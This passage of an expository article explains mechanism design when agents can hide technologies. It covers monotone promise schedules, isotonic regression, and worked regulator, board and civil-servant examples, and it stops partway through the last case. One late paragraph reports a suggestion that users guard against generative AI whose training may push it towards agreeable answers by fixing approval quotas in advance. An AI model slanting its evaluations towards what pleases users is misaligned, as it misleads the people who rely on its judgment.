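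Gan and Li prove the clamping result only for nested types. They do not state the following extension to types that are not all nested, which is derived from their argument. Let the upper limit at T be the largest value of the curve among types contained in T, and the lower limit be the smallest value among types that contain T. Neither limit falls as the set grows. The proof that clamping preserves truthfulness compares only types where one contains the other. The proof that the principal gains treats each type separately, and the proof that she can deliver the clamped promises uses only the fact that a larger set of technologies gives her a larger choice set. None of these steps requires that, in every pair of types, one contains the other, so the argument still holds.

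For example, let the curve be 4 for the engineer with A, 1 for the engineer with B and 2 for the engineer with both. (The value for both can differ from 4 and 1 if the two designs can be combined into a hybrid.) The upper limits are 4, 1 and 4, and the lower limits are 2, 1 and 2, so the engineer with B gets exactly 1. Suppose that the three types are equally likely and that the principal again loses the square of each promise's distance from the curve. She would like to promise 4 to the engineer with A and 2 to the engineer with both, but the engineer with both would then hide B. To prevent this with the smallest loss, she promises these two engineers the same amount x, and (x − 4)² + (x − 2)² is smallest at x = 3.

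Her best promises are therefore 3, 1 and 3, with a total loss of 2. If she wrongly put the types in a single line, with A below B and B below the type with both, she would also require B's promise to be at least as high as A's. The best schedule would then promise 7/3 to everyone, and her loss would be 14/3, more than twice as much. The extra loss would come from stopping the engineer with B from posing as the engineer with A, which he can't do anyway because he doesn't have A.

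Without nesting, the number of types can grow very quickly with the number of designs. Ten designs, each available or not, give 1,024 types. The principal need only compare sets that differ by one design, because the other comparisons follow from these, but that still leaves 5,120 comparisons. Since her payoff is concave in each promise and every comparison is a simple inequality, a computer can solve the problem for a moderate number of designs. But the types no longer form a single line along which to draw the schedule.

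Gan and Li drop nesting in one proof by letting each type gain extra technologies in any pattern. The principal promises an agent with an enlarged set the amount she promised the largest original type whose set it contains. This promise never falls as the set grows, so the agent still reports everything.

### When a report is only evidence

Long before anyone modelled hidden technologies this way, economists had studied agents who can withhold proof but can't forge it. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) gave each type its own list of claims it could make and worked out for which lists the revelation principle still holds.

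*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz 2017) revisits their example of how it can fail. Of three types, the first can certify himself as type 1 or type 2, the second as type 2 or type 3, and the third only as type 3. All three prefer a large grant to a small one, and the principal wants to give the small grant to type 1 and the large grant to the other two. She can do so by giving the large grant only to those certified as type 3, because type 1 can't get that certificate and type 2 can get it by lying.

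No rule that rewards honesty would work here. If type 2 is to tell the truth, his certificate must earn the large grant, and then type 1 will get the same certificate. This happens because type 1 can pass as type 2, and type 2 can pass as type 3, but type 1 can't pass as type 3. Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* excludes such cases. Despite its name, the condition doesn't require nested types. As Guo and Shmaya point out, hidden projects always satisfy it, because an agent who can show a set of projects can also show any subset.

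Strausz restores the principle by letting the mechanism specify the proof as well as the grant. Someone who says he is type 2 must present the type 3 certificate to collect the large grant. Type 2 can now report honestly, and type 1 can't copy him.

Verification may also be unreliable. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, consider sellers who check whether a customer is a student, and tests that some impostors pass. If a fake design could get past the principal, a schedule that never falls would no longer be enough. Suppose an engineer who submits a fake design collects the larger promise half the time and gets a floor of 0 when the principal catches him. She then couldn't promise any type more than twice what she promises a smaller type, or the smaller type would take the gamble. Hidden technologies avoid this extra constraint only if she never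 accepts a fake.

In models of evidence, the principal usually has the same actions open to her whatever the agent shows, and she uses the evidence to estimate what each action is worth. Even when the evidence is perfect, her estimates can therefore depend on what she suspects the agent is hiding. When the engineer shows only the rebuild, his employer doesn't have this problem, because the rebuild is worth the same to her whether or not she suspects that he is hiding a kit.

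Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, use the example of a dean with one post to give to a department. Each department wants the post and knows more than the dean about the person it would hire. Suppose a hire is worth 2 or 8 to the dean with equal probability, and half of the departments at each value have papers that prove it. Departments with proof of an 8 submit it, and those with proof of a 2 withhold it.

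Of every twelve departments, three will prove that their hire is worth 8 and nine will send nothing. Six of those nine have no papers, and their hires are worth 5 on average. The other three have papers showing that their hire is worth 2, and they withhold them. The average over all nine is 4, so the dean has to treat every silent department's hire as worth 4, although no hire is worth that.

Suppose she could also give the post to a department whose hire is certainly worth 3. She prefers a silent department, whose hire is worth 4 on average, but would like to know which silent departments are hiding a 2. A department hiding a 2 will send its proof only if doing so wins the post at least as often as silence does. She wants the proof so that she can give the post to someone else, so she gains nothing by promising the post in return. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that in a broad class of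 problems like this, the principal does as well without commitment as with it.

The engineer's employer gains from commitment because she can keep the same promise in different ways. With an even chance that the kit exists, promising 1 after either report gives her 2.75 on average. Without commitment, the engineer would always hide the kit, and the employer would get 2.

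## Finding the best promise schedule

The principal now has a much smaller problem than the one she started with. If f(T) is the probability she gives to type T, she chooses promises to

maximise Σ f(T) · V(T, U(T)), where U never falls as T grows and stays inside the band.

Each type has his own term in the sum (or in the integral, with a continuum of types), and a promise to one type doesn't affect what the principal can earn from another. The only constraint linking the promises is that they can't fall as the type rises. If the complete-information curve falls somewhere, she still has to decide where to depart from it and what to promise instead.

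### Follow the curve or go flat

Gan and Li prove that at least one best schedule divides the types into intervals, and within each interval she either promises every type exactly u_c(T) or promises them all the same amount. They also prove that there are at most K *flat segments*, the intervals with a common promise that differs from the curve. Here K is the number of separate stretches on which the curve falls, counting a sudden drop as a stretch.

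So she never gains from most compromises, such as promising each type something halfway between the curve and a constant, or letting promises climb at half the curve's pace. Suppose the curve rises continuously, falls once and then rises again. Her schedule then has one flat segment, and she only has to choose its level, because the segment starts where the rising curve first reaches that level and ends where the curve climbs back to it.

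### Why the best schedule has this shape

The proof takes a schedule that is already truthful and inside the band, and improves it. Sort the types into runs according to whether their promises are above the curve, on it or below it. In a run where the promises are above the curve, the principal keeps the first promise and lets later ones rise only when the curve forces them to:

new promise to T = the larger of the run's first promise and the highest u_c in the run up to T.

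The old promises never fell and were above the curve throughout the run, so each was at least as large as both of these numbers. The new promise is therefore no higher than the old one, and it is never below u_c(T). Moving the promises towards the curve without crossing it can't hurt her. The promises also stay in order, because the new ones start where the old ones did, never fall and end no higher. Each new promise either repeats the previous one or lies on the curve.

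Where the promises are below the curve, she instead keeps the run's last promise and gives each earlier type the smaller of that promise and the lowest value of u_c from his type to the end of the run.

The clamped schedule in the five-type example promised 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when the curve was 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5. The promises to types 3 and 4 are above the curve. Type 3's promise stays at 3, and type 4's drops from 4 to 3 because nothing in the run forces it higher. Type 2's promise is the only one below the curve, so it stays at 2. The schedule is now 1, 2, 3, 3, 5.

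It still has a fault, which the counting half of the proof removes. Gan and Li use a continuum of types, but the idea is easier to see with a finite number. Suppose every type has positive probability and V has a single peak for each type. Suppose also that a best schedule promises the higher of two neighbouring types strictly more.

- The lower type's promise can't be below his curve value, or the principal could raise it slightly and gain.
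- The higher type's promise can't be above his curve value, or she could lower it slightly and gain.

A best schedule promises two neighboring types different amounts only if the curve rises from the lower type to the higher one. Each falling stretch of the curve therefore lies inside a single flat segment of the schedule, where every type is promised the same amount.

The curve also falls somewhere on every flat segment. If it didn't, the same small adjustments at the segment's two ends would show that the curve is no higher than the common promise at the top type and no lower at the bottom type. The curve would then equal the promise throughout the segment, and the principal wouldn't have left it. Each flat segment therefore uses up at least one falling stretch, so there can't be more than K flat segments.

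In the schedule 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, types 2 and 3 have different promises even though the curve falls from 4 to 2 between them. Raising type 2's promise to 3 moves it closer to his curve value of 4 and changes no other promise. If the principal's loss on each type is the squared distance between his promise and his curve value, her total loss over the five types has gone from 6 to 5 to 2. Neither step increased her loss on any type, so her beliefs about the types haven't mattered yet. To improve on 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, she would have to change the promise that types 2 and 3 share. Lowering it helps her with type 3 and hurts her with type 2. Raising it helps her with type 2 but hurts her with type 3, and also with type 4, whose promise would have to rise too. Whether either change is worth making depends on how likely she thinks each type is.

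### The five types in full

To put numbers on the trade, we need choice sets that produce this curve. Let type 1 have only the default set. Suppose that after any report the principal can give the agent any payoff from 0 to 6, and that her delivery value is

V(T, u) = H(T) − (u − u_c(T))²,

where H(T) is 0, 15, 27, 32 and 48 for the five types. H(T) is what she would earn if she knew the type. Gan and Li use choice sets of this shape in one of their proofs. Let C(T) contain every pair with u between 0 and 6 and v between −25 and V(T, u). The region under a parabola is convex, so lotteries add nothing new.

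The choice sets also have to nest, which means that V must never fall from one type to the next at any promise. The differences are:

| Step up | Change in V at promise u | Smallest value for u from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 to 2 | 6u | 0, at u = 0 |
| Type 2 to 3 | 24 − 4u | 0, at u = 6 |
| Type 3 to 4 | 2u | 0, at u = 0 |
| Type 4 to 5 | 4u | 0, at u = 0 |

None is negative, so the sets nest, but barely. If H(3) were 26 instead of 27, the principal would get 10 from type 3 at a promise of 6, compared with 11 from type 2, so a larger set of technologies would make her worse off.

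H(T) doesn't depend on the promise, so it drops out of her choice. She only has to minimise the average squared distance from the curve. Let the probabilities be 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The curve falls once, between types 2 and 3, so they get a common promise x, which costs her

0.1(x − 4)² + 0.4(x − 2)².

Her combined loss on types 2 and 3 is smallest when she promises both the weighted average, (0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 2)/0.5 = 2.4. Since 2.4 lies between 1 and 3, she can leave the other types on the curve. Her best schedule is 1, 2.4, 2.4, 3, 5. She loses 0.256 on type 2 and 0.064 on type 3, or 0.32 in total.

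| Schedule | Promises | Loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 25.10 |
| Best schedule | 1, 2.4, 2.4, 3, 5 | 0.32 | 24.78 |
| Lower limit of the band | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 0.40 | 24.70 |
| Upper limit of the band | 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1.70 | 23.40 |
| Best single promise | 2.7 to everyone | 2.01 | 23.09 |

The lower limit does nearly as well as the best schedule because it gives type 3 exactly what she wants to give him, and type 3 is four times as likely as type 2.

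She would do worse without commitment. If she picked her favourite outcome based on whatever the agent showed her, types 3 and 4 would both pose as type 2 and get 4. The agent's payoffs would match the upper limit of the band, but she would earn 15 from each of types 2, 3 and 4, and her average would be 18.6. Promising the upper limit and delivering it in the way that is best for her gives the agent the same payoffs and raises her average by 4.8.

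Now change the probabilities to 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so that type 2 is the common one. The best common promise for types 2 and 3 is 2.6/0.7, or about 3.71. That is more than the 3 she wants to promise type 4, who would hide technologies to get it. Type 4 therefore has to join the segment, and the best promise for the three types together is

(0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3)/0.8 = 3.625.

The schedule is 1, 3.625, 3.625, 3.625, 5, with a loss of about 0.39. A flat segment can therefore extend beyond the types where the curve falls. On this curve, it includes type 4 exactly when type 2 is more likely than type 3, because only then does the probability-weighted average of their values, 4 and 2, exceed type 4's value of 3. It never includes type 1 or type 5, whose values are 1 and 5, because any average of 4, 2 and 3 lies between 2 and 4.

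Under both sets of probabilities, type 2 gets less than he would if the principal knew his type, and type 3 gets more. Gan and Li see this as an explanation for why organisations often pay nothing extra for a slightly better proposal and often fail to make full use of the options that people bring them. The theorem implies that neither practice occurs without the other in the model, but Gan and Li offer no data on real organisations, and uniform pay scales and standard approval rules could have many other causes.

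### Merging neighbours that are out of order

Statisticians have been solving this problem since the 1950s under the name *isotonic regression*. When they expect a quantity to rise but their noisy measurements sometimes fall, they find the rising sequence closest to the data. Here the curve takes the place of the data, and the probabilities are the weights. Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on the method in Amsterdam in 1958 (De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009, *Isotone Optimization in R*).

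The standard method, *pooling adjacent violators*, handles any concave V. In the principal's terms, it works as follows:

1. Put each type in a group of his own, with u_c(T) as the group's promise.
2. If some group has a higher promise than the next group up, merge the two. Give the merged group the promise u, no lower than the floor, that maximises the sum of f(T) · V(T, u) over its members.
3. Repeat until the promises are in order.

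With n types there are at most n − 1 merges, because each merge reduces the number of groups by one. The five-type example needs one merge with the first set of probabilities and two with the second.

The method works because two neighbours share a promise in the best schedule if the curve falls between them. The principal can therefore treat them as one type whose delivery value is the weighted sum of theirs. A sum of concave functions is concave, so she now has the same problem with one type fewer and can repeat the argument. It doesn't matter which such pair she merges first. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, prove that any solution the procedure produces is optimal when the data are in a single line, for a family of criteria that includes averages and quantiles.

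K is only an upper limit because merged groups may themselves have to be merged. Suppose that four equally likely types have the curve 4, 2, 3, 1 and that losses are again squared. The curve falls twice, from 4 to 2 and from 3 to 1. Choosing the best level for each fall separately gives promises of 3 and 2, which are out of order, so all four types must be merged into one group at 2.5.

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *A Fast Scaling Algorithm for Minimizing Separable Convex Functions*, study the general problem of minimizing a sum of convex losses subject to x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The principal's problem takes this form with −V as the loss. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*, use pooling with general convex losses to train prediction models with extra weight on their worst errors.

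### How the shape of V sets the level

The best common promise in the five-type example is a weighted average because the loss there is squared, and other delivery values give other answers. In the engineer's firm, the curve is 4 for the engineer with only the rebuild and 1 for the engineer with both designs, so the principal merges them. Raising the common promise one unit above 1 increases her payoff by 0.5 if he has only the rebuild and lowers it by 1 if he has both designs. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, and the best common promise is 1 rather than 2.5, the average of the two curve values.

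This example is typical of a principal with a finite list of options. Her delivery value then consists of straight pieces that meet at the agent's payoffs from single options, and a sum of such functions always has a peak at a corner or at an end of the range. So she has a best schedule in which every promise equals the floor or the agent's payoff from a single option. She may still need a lottery to deliver a promise, as when she promises 1 to the engineer who has only the rebuild.

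If the principal's loss is the distance from the curve instead of its square, the best promise for a group is its weighted median. In the five-type example, the first set of probabilities then gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, the lower limit of the band, and the second gives 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, the upper limit. But different payoffs can lead to the same schedule. Jordan and colleagues show that the same solution is best under all losses that make the same kind of summary, such as the average, the best common value. For example, if V(T, u) = H(T) + u_c(T) ln u − u, the principal's payoff still peaks at u_c(T) but falls faster below the peak than above it. The best promise for types 2 and 3 solves 0.1(4/u − 1) + 0.4(2/u − 1) = 0, which again gives 2.4.

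None of this holds without concavity. If the engineer's firm cannot use lotteries, merging the two types would lead the principal to promise 4 to both and earn 2, although she earns 2.5 by promising them 0 and 1. Gagneux, Massias and Soubies (2025), in *Proximal Operators of Sorted Nonconvex Penalties*, find the same weakness in signal processing, where pooling without convexity is only guaranteed to reach a *local* optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

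### Working through the types in order

Gan and Li suggest *dynamic programming* for a finite number of types. It solves the problem for the first type, then for the first two, and so on, reusing each answer in the next step. Rote (2019), in *Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming*, gives a version that suits the principal's problem. Let L_k(x) be her smallest possible loss on the first k types if type k gets exactly x. Then

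L_k(x) = (loss on type k at x) + the smallest L_{k−1}(z) over all z ≤ x.

At each step she records p_k, the x at which L_k is smallest. It is the promise she would make to type k if no higher type existed. Once she reaches the top type, she works back down. The top type gets his p, and every other type gets

U(k) = the smaller of U(k+1) and p_k.

With the first set of probabilities in the five-type example, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 4. She can give both types what she wants to because 4 is above 1. She would like to promise type 3 only 2, but then type 2 could get no more than 2. The loss on the two types together is smallest at 2.4, so p₃ = 2.4. Then p₄ = 3 and p₅ = 5. Going back down, types 5, 4 and 3 are promised 5, 3 and 2.4. Type 2 is promised the smaller of 2.4 and 4, which is 2.4, and type 1 is promised 1.

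With the second set, the recorded numbers are 1, 4, about 3.71, 3.625 and 5. The backward pass then lowers type 3's 3.71 and type 2's 4 to 3.625, replacing the second merge used before.

Rote shows that with squared losses the two methods do almost the same arithmetic and take a number of steps proportional to the number of types, n. With absolute losses, his method takes on the order of n log n steps and is much simpler to program than equally fast earlier methods. His method also finds the answer for the first k types along the way, which is useful to a principal who is unsure how high the types go.

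Dynamic programming also works when V isn't concave. The principal can list a finite number of possible promises and, for each type and each promise on the list, store the best choice for the types below. These stored choices replace the short backward rule, which no longer applies. For the engineer without lotteries, she would find the better schedule that merging missed. This requires a table with one entry for every type and every promise, and the answer is only as precise as the list of promises. *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming* (2026) extends Rote's recursion to data ordered in two directions at once, an ordering that arises when agents can have more of one kind of technology and less of another.

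### Checking an answer

Some mistakes are visible without any probabilities. When V has a single peak for every type, each of the following means that the principal can do better:

- **A flat segment where the curve only rises.** In the schedule 1, 2.4, 2.4, 4, 4, types 4 and 5 share a promise although the curve rises from 3 to 5. She should separate them.
- **Two promises on one falling stretch.** This was the fault in 1, 2, 3, 3, 5.
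- **A promise outside the band.** Someone might pool types 2, 3 and 4 at their weighted average of 2.5 under the first set of probabilities, for a loss of 0.35. But type 4's lower limit is 3, and raising his promise alone to 3 cuts the loss to 0.325.
- **A lone type off the curve.** If no neighbour has the same promise, she has room to move his towards u_c(T).

A schedule can pass all four tests and still have the wrong level. The schedule 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 has the right shape under the first set of probabilities, but she loses 0.5 with it. This error can be detected by multiplying each type's probability by the slope of V at his promise and adding the results over the flat segment. The slope is 2(u_c(T) − U(T)), so types 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.2, −0.8 and 0. The total is −0.6, so the common promise is too high.

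At the segment's best level, the contributions of its types sum to zero. No partial sum from the top of the segment can be positive, because otherwise she could gain by raising the promises of the upper types alone. In the second schedule, types 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.45, −0.325 and −0.125, so the sums from the top are −0.125, −0.45 and 0. Since V is concave, a schedule that no small change improves is the best overall. De Leeuw and colleagues set out these conditions for general convex losses.

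It is also possible to compute a single type's promise without solving for the others. Take every group of neighbouring types that includes him, and find the best common promise for each group. For each possible bottom member, note the smallest of these promises. The type's own promise is the largest of the numbers noted. H. D. Brunk published this formula for averages in 1955, and Chatterjee and Ghoshal (2026), in *Pointwise Minmax Representations for Total Variation Denoising on Graphs*, prove a version for general convex losses. For type 3 under the first set of probabilities, it gives:

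| Group starts at | Ends at type 3 | Ends at type 4 | Ends at type 5 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2.00 | 2.125 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| Type 2 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 3.125 | 2.40 |
| Type 3 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The largest number in the last column is 2.4, as before. The formula also works for types that aren't nested if suitable sets of types replace the groups of neighbours. For the engineers with design A, design B or both, it again gives promises of 3, 1 and 3.

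Chatterjee and Ghoshal also describe the case where several schedules are equally good. The promises that the best schedules make to each type then form an interval, and one best schedule gives every type its lowest promise while another gives every type its highest. In the engineer's firm, this happens when the chance that the kit exists is exactly one in three. Any common promise from 1 to 4 then earns the principal 2. But she can't choose each type's promise separately from its interval. Promising 1 after "rebuild only" and 4 after "rebuild and kit" earns her only 1.

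## Three worked cases: a test designer, an executive and a civil servant

To apply the method, the principal has to work out the choice sets and the complete-information curve from the setting. Gan and Li do this for a test designer, a chief executive with business plans and a civil servant who knows how to carry out reforms. In each case the curve has at most one falling stretch, so by their theorem the principal has at most one flat promise to choose. They solve the cases in symbols, but numbers make it easier to see what she gives up and how much depends on the way she delivers the promise.

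### A test designer who wants approval

A regulator has to approve or reject a product, and three products in ten are good. She gets 1 if she approves a good product or rejects a bad one, and 0 otherwise. She relies on a designer to test the product, and he gets 1 whenever she approves it, good or bad.

The designer's type T is the accuracy of the best test he can run. T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A test of accuracy T gives the right result with probability 0.5 + T, so it is a coin toss at 0 and perfect at 0.5. He can also run any less informative test, for example by deliberately blurring his best one. The regulator can judge any test he shows her, but she can't tell whether he could have run a better one.

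Both payoffs in the choice set are probabilities: his is the chance that she approves, and hers is the chance that she decides correctly. Without a test, she can reject everything, which gives the pair (0, 0.7), or approve everything, which gives (1, 0.3). The floor is therefore 0. A test also lets her approve only the products that pass. A product passes with probability

0.3(0.5 + T) + 0.7(0.5 − T) = 0.5 − 0.4T,

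and approving every pass gives the pair (0.5 − 0.4T, 0.5 + T). The upper edge of C(T) runs in a straight line from (0, 0.7) to this point, and in another from there to (1, 0.3).

If the regulator knew T, she would compare the 0.5 + T she gets by approving every pass with the 0.7 she gets by rejecting everything. Below T = 0.2 she would reject everything, because even a product that passes is more likely bad than good. Above 0.2 she would approve every pass. The complete-information curve is 0 below T = 0.2, jumps to 0.42 there, and then falls along 0.5 − 0.4T to 0.3, because a more accurate test lets fewer bad products through. The designer prefers the least accurate test that still gets products approved.

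Without commitment, the regulator gains nothing from any of the designer's tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor and a judge with these same payoffs, where three defendants in ten are guilty. After a full investigation, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the investigation was designed, because an incriminating result leaves guilt and innocence equally likely. In the same way, a designer whose accuracy is above 0.2 can blur his test until approving a pass is equally likely to be right or wrong. The regulator approves the passes and is right 70% of the time, the same as if she rejected everything.

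To find the best schedule with commitment, we need the slope of V on either side of its peak. If the regulator approves slightly more of the products that passed, her payoff changes, per unit of approval, by the chance that such a product is good minus the chance that it is bad:

(T − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.4T).

Once she has approved every pass, any further approvals have to come from the products that failed. Her payoff then changes by

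−(T + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.4T)

per unit. At T = 0.3, the two slopes are about 0.26 and −0.81. At T = 0.5 they are 1 and −1, since a perfect test leaves no doubt about any product.

Designers below 0.2 get a promise of 0, and all the others get a common promise ū. Let T* be the accuracy at which a test passes exactly a share ū of products, so that ū = 0.5 − 0.4T*. If the regulator raises ū slightly, she gains on the types from 0.2 to T*, because she approves more of their passes. She loses on the types above T*, because she approves more of their failures. At the best ū the gains and losses balance:

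∫ from 0.2 to T* of (T − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.4T) dT = ∫ from T* to 0.5 of (T + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.4T) dT.

The left side equals 2.625 ln(0.42/(0.5 − 0.4T*)) − 2.5(T* − 0.2), and the right side equals 2.5(0.5 − T*) − 2.625 ln(0.7/(0.5 + 0.4T*)). Both sides equal about 0.071 when T* is about 0.426, which gives ū ≈ 0.33.

| Accuracy T | Share that passes | Approval rate if she knew T | What she does under the best schedule |
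|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0 | Rejects everything |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Approves 87% of passes |
| 0.426 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Approves every pass |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Approves every pass and 4% of failures |

On average she is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 79% if she knew T. So once she can commit, hiding his accuracy lowers her success rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

### The quota and its minimum standard

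Gan and Li show that the regulator can get the same outcome without asking the designer for his type, by using a *quota rule with a minimum standard*. The designer picks any test he can run. The regulator ranks the test's possible results by how likely the product is to be good given each one. She approves from the top down until her overall chance of approving reaches 0.33, but never approves a product whose result makes it more likely bad than good. If approving every product with a given result would exceed the quota, she approves only some of them, chosen at random.

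A designer with an accuracy below 0.2 can't produce a result that meets the standard, so he gets nothing. One with an accuracy of 0.3 fills the quota with his best test. Only 30% of products pass a perfect test, so the designer who has one blurs it until about 4% of the failures show up as passes. A product that passes is then good with probability 0.91, well above the standard, and he gets his promised 0.33. The regulator is as well off as if he had shown her the perfect test and she had approved 4% of the failures, but she never has to approve a product that she knows is bad.

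The minimum standard matters because two designers in five have an accuracy below 0.2. If the regulator kept the quota of 0.33 but dropped the standard, she would have to approve a third of their products as well and would be right only about 75.6% of the time.

A designer with an accuracy of 0.3 can also fill the quota with a test of accuracy 0.2, which is worthless to the regulator. He is indifferent between the two tests, so the rule needs either the usual convention that he picks the one she prefers or a quota that rises very slightly with accuracy.

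### Quotas when she doesn't know what he wants

To set that quota, the regulator needs to know how likely each accuracy is and that the designer wants approval. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their designer's payoff is the regulator's plus a bias, which depends only on her decision and may be of any size and favour either approval or rejection. She doesn't know his bias or which tests he can run, except that he can always show her nothing. Like Guo and Shmaya's principal, she minimises her largest possible regret, measured here against what she would get if she knew his bias and his tests.

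They prove that no rule does better than a plain quota, a fixed chance of approval that applies whatever test he shows. With three good products in ten and the same payoffs, the quota comes out at about 0.225. If it is too high, the worst case is a designer who has no useful test. Each product she then approves costs her 0.4 on average, so her regret is 0.4q for a quota of q. If the quota is too low, the worst case is a test that passes every good product and some bad ones. When it passes a share p of all products, her regret is

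(p − q)(0.6/p − 1).

This is largest at p = √(0.6q), where it equals 0.6 + q − 2√(0.6q). The two regrets are equal at q ≈ 0.225, where both are about 0.09. If she instead approves whatever looks better than even, her regret can reach 0.3, the full value of a perfect test. She loses all of it when a designer who dislikes approvals has a perfect test and shows her nothing.

The minimum standard has disappeared because of the same designer. With a standard, a worthless test leads to no approvals and a good test leads to some, so a designer who wants rejections will hide the good test. Under a plain quota, every test leads to the same approval rate. His choice then affects only the payoff he shares with the regulator, so he shows her the most useful test he has. The standard is therefore worth having only if she is fairly sure that he wants approval.

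His shared interest in good decisions, however slight, also matters. If he cares only about how often she approves, every test is equally good for him under a quota. Bergemann and colleagues show that if he then chooses the test that is worst for her, her best quota is the one she would set without a test, which here means rejecting everything. They reach the same quota when his bias can depend on whether the product is good. It is also best when the regulator maximises her worst possible payoff instead of minimising her regret.

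Bergemann and colleagues suggest that people who rely on generative AI could use quotas in the same way. A user may not know how strongly training has pushed a model towards agreeable answers, or which sources and tools it has used. The user could decide in advance to approve, say, 5% of flagged transactions, and use the model's evaluation to choose which ones. The result covers only general biases towards certain actions. They acknowledge that some of the biases researchers have documented vary with the facts of the case, and for those the best quota becomes the conservative one. A fixed quota also assumes that the user knows roughly how common good cases are. If fraud doubled, for example, the user would still approve 5%.

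### An executive with better plans than he admits

A company's board can't see how hard its chief executive works. It sees only whether the year ends in success, worth 1 to the company, or failure, worth 0. The probability of success is 0.2 if he shirks. Carrying out a business plan raises it by an amount that depends on the plan, but the effort costs him 0.1. His type T is the success probability of his best plan, and he also has weaker ones. The board can check any plan he shows it, and he can't carry out a plan without its approval. It can pay him a fixed salary and a bonus for success, neither of which can be negative.

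A plan is useful only if the bonus makes him want to carry it out. With a bonus b, he gets Tb − 0.1 from working on the plan and 0.2b from shirking, so b has to be at least 0.1/(T − 0.2). If the board pays exactly this bonus and no salary, he gets

0.1T/(T − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.02/(T − 0.2),

and the board keeps T − 0.1T/(T − 0.2). Its alternative is to let him shirk for no pay, which gives the pair (0, 0.2), so the floor is 0. The plan is better for the board when (T − 0.2)² is more than 0.1T, which holds for every T above 0.4.

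The complete-information curve is therefore 0 for plans below 0.4 and 0.02/(T − 0.2) above that. Among plans above 0.4, better ones earn him less because it's easier to make him work on them. If his effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points instead of 30, a smaller bonus is enough to cover its cost.

| Best plan | Bonus needed | Executive's payoff | Board's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
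| Success probability 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0667 | 0.333 |
| Success probability 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Suppose these are the only two types. An executive with the better plan would rather show the weaker one and collect the bigger bonus, so the board makes both the same promise, somewhere from 0.04 to 0.0667.

The board can promise the weaker executive less than 0.0667 by approving his plan only some of the time and otherwise letting him shirk unpaid. Each unit by which it lowers his promise reduces the board's payoff by (0.333 − 0.2)/0.0667 = 2. It can promise the better executive more than 0.04 by adding a fixed salary, which reduces its payoff by 1 per unit. If the weaker type has probability f, raising the common promise slightly changes the board's expected payoff by 2f − (1 − f) per unit, which is positive when f is above one third.

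If f is above one third, the board promises both types 0.0667. It always approves the weaker plan and pays that executive only the bonus. The executive with the better plan gets his bonus of 0.2 and a fixed salary of about 0.027. The salary doesn't motivate him to work, but without it he would hide the plan. If f is below one third, the board promises both types 0.04 and approves the weaker plan with probability 0.04/0.0667 = 0.6. It rejects that plan the other 40% of the time, even though approving it would make both sides better off.

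If the two types are equally likely, the board earns 0.433 on average under the higher promise and 0.42 under the lower one. It would earn 0.447 if it knew the executive's type. If the board couldn't commit, an executive with the better plan would always hide it, and the board would earn 0.333 with either type.

With a third type, the board uses both instruments at once. Suppose some executives have a best plan of 0.6, which pays them 0.05 under the smallest bonus that makes them work. Let the probabilities of the 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 types be a quarter, a half and a quarter. The board loses ((T − 0.2)² − 0.1T)/0.02 for each unit it takes away from an executive of type T, which is 2 for the 0.5 type and 5 for the 0.6 type. Raising the promise from 0.04 to 0.05 gains the board ¼ × 2 + ½ × 5 − ¼ = 2.75 per unit. Raising it further would change the board's payoff by ¼ × 2 − ½ − ¼ = −0.25 per unit,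 so the board promises 0.05. It approves the 0.5 plan three times in four, always approves the 0.6 plan with only a bonus, and always approves the 0.7 plan with a bonus and a salary of 0.01.

Gan and Li see this as a reason boards may hold back on middling plans and pay executives with excellent plans a salary unrelated to results. The result depends heavily on the board controlling which plans go ahead. Suppose the executive with the 0.7 plan could show the 0.5 plan, accept its bonus of one third and then secretly carry out the better one. He would earn 0.7/3 − 0.1 = 0.133, twice what the weaker executive gets from the same contract, so an equal promise would no longer stop him from hiding the better plan. Gan and Li avoid this by assuming he needs the board's permission, and perhaps its money, to use any plan outside the default. That assumption is more plausible for a new factory than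 for a better way to run the sales team.

### A civil servant who dislikes change

A politician wants a reform but doesn't know how to carry one out, and depends on a civil servant who does. Reforms go in one of two directions, and only one of them is right. A reform of size d gives the politician d if the direction is right and −d if it's wrong. The civil servant gets the same, minus 0.8d because he dislikes change. His type T is the largest reform he knows how to carry out, in either direction. The politician can leave things as they are, which gives both 0. She can also pick a fight with the civil service, which lowers his payoff by 1 and hers by 0.5.

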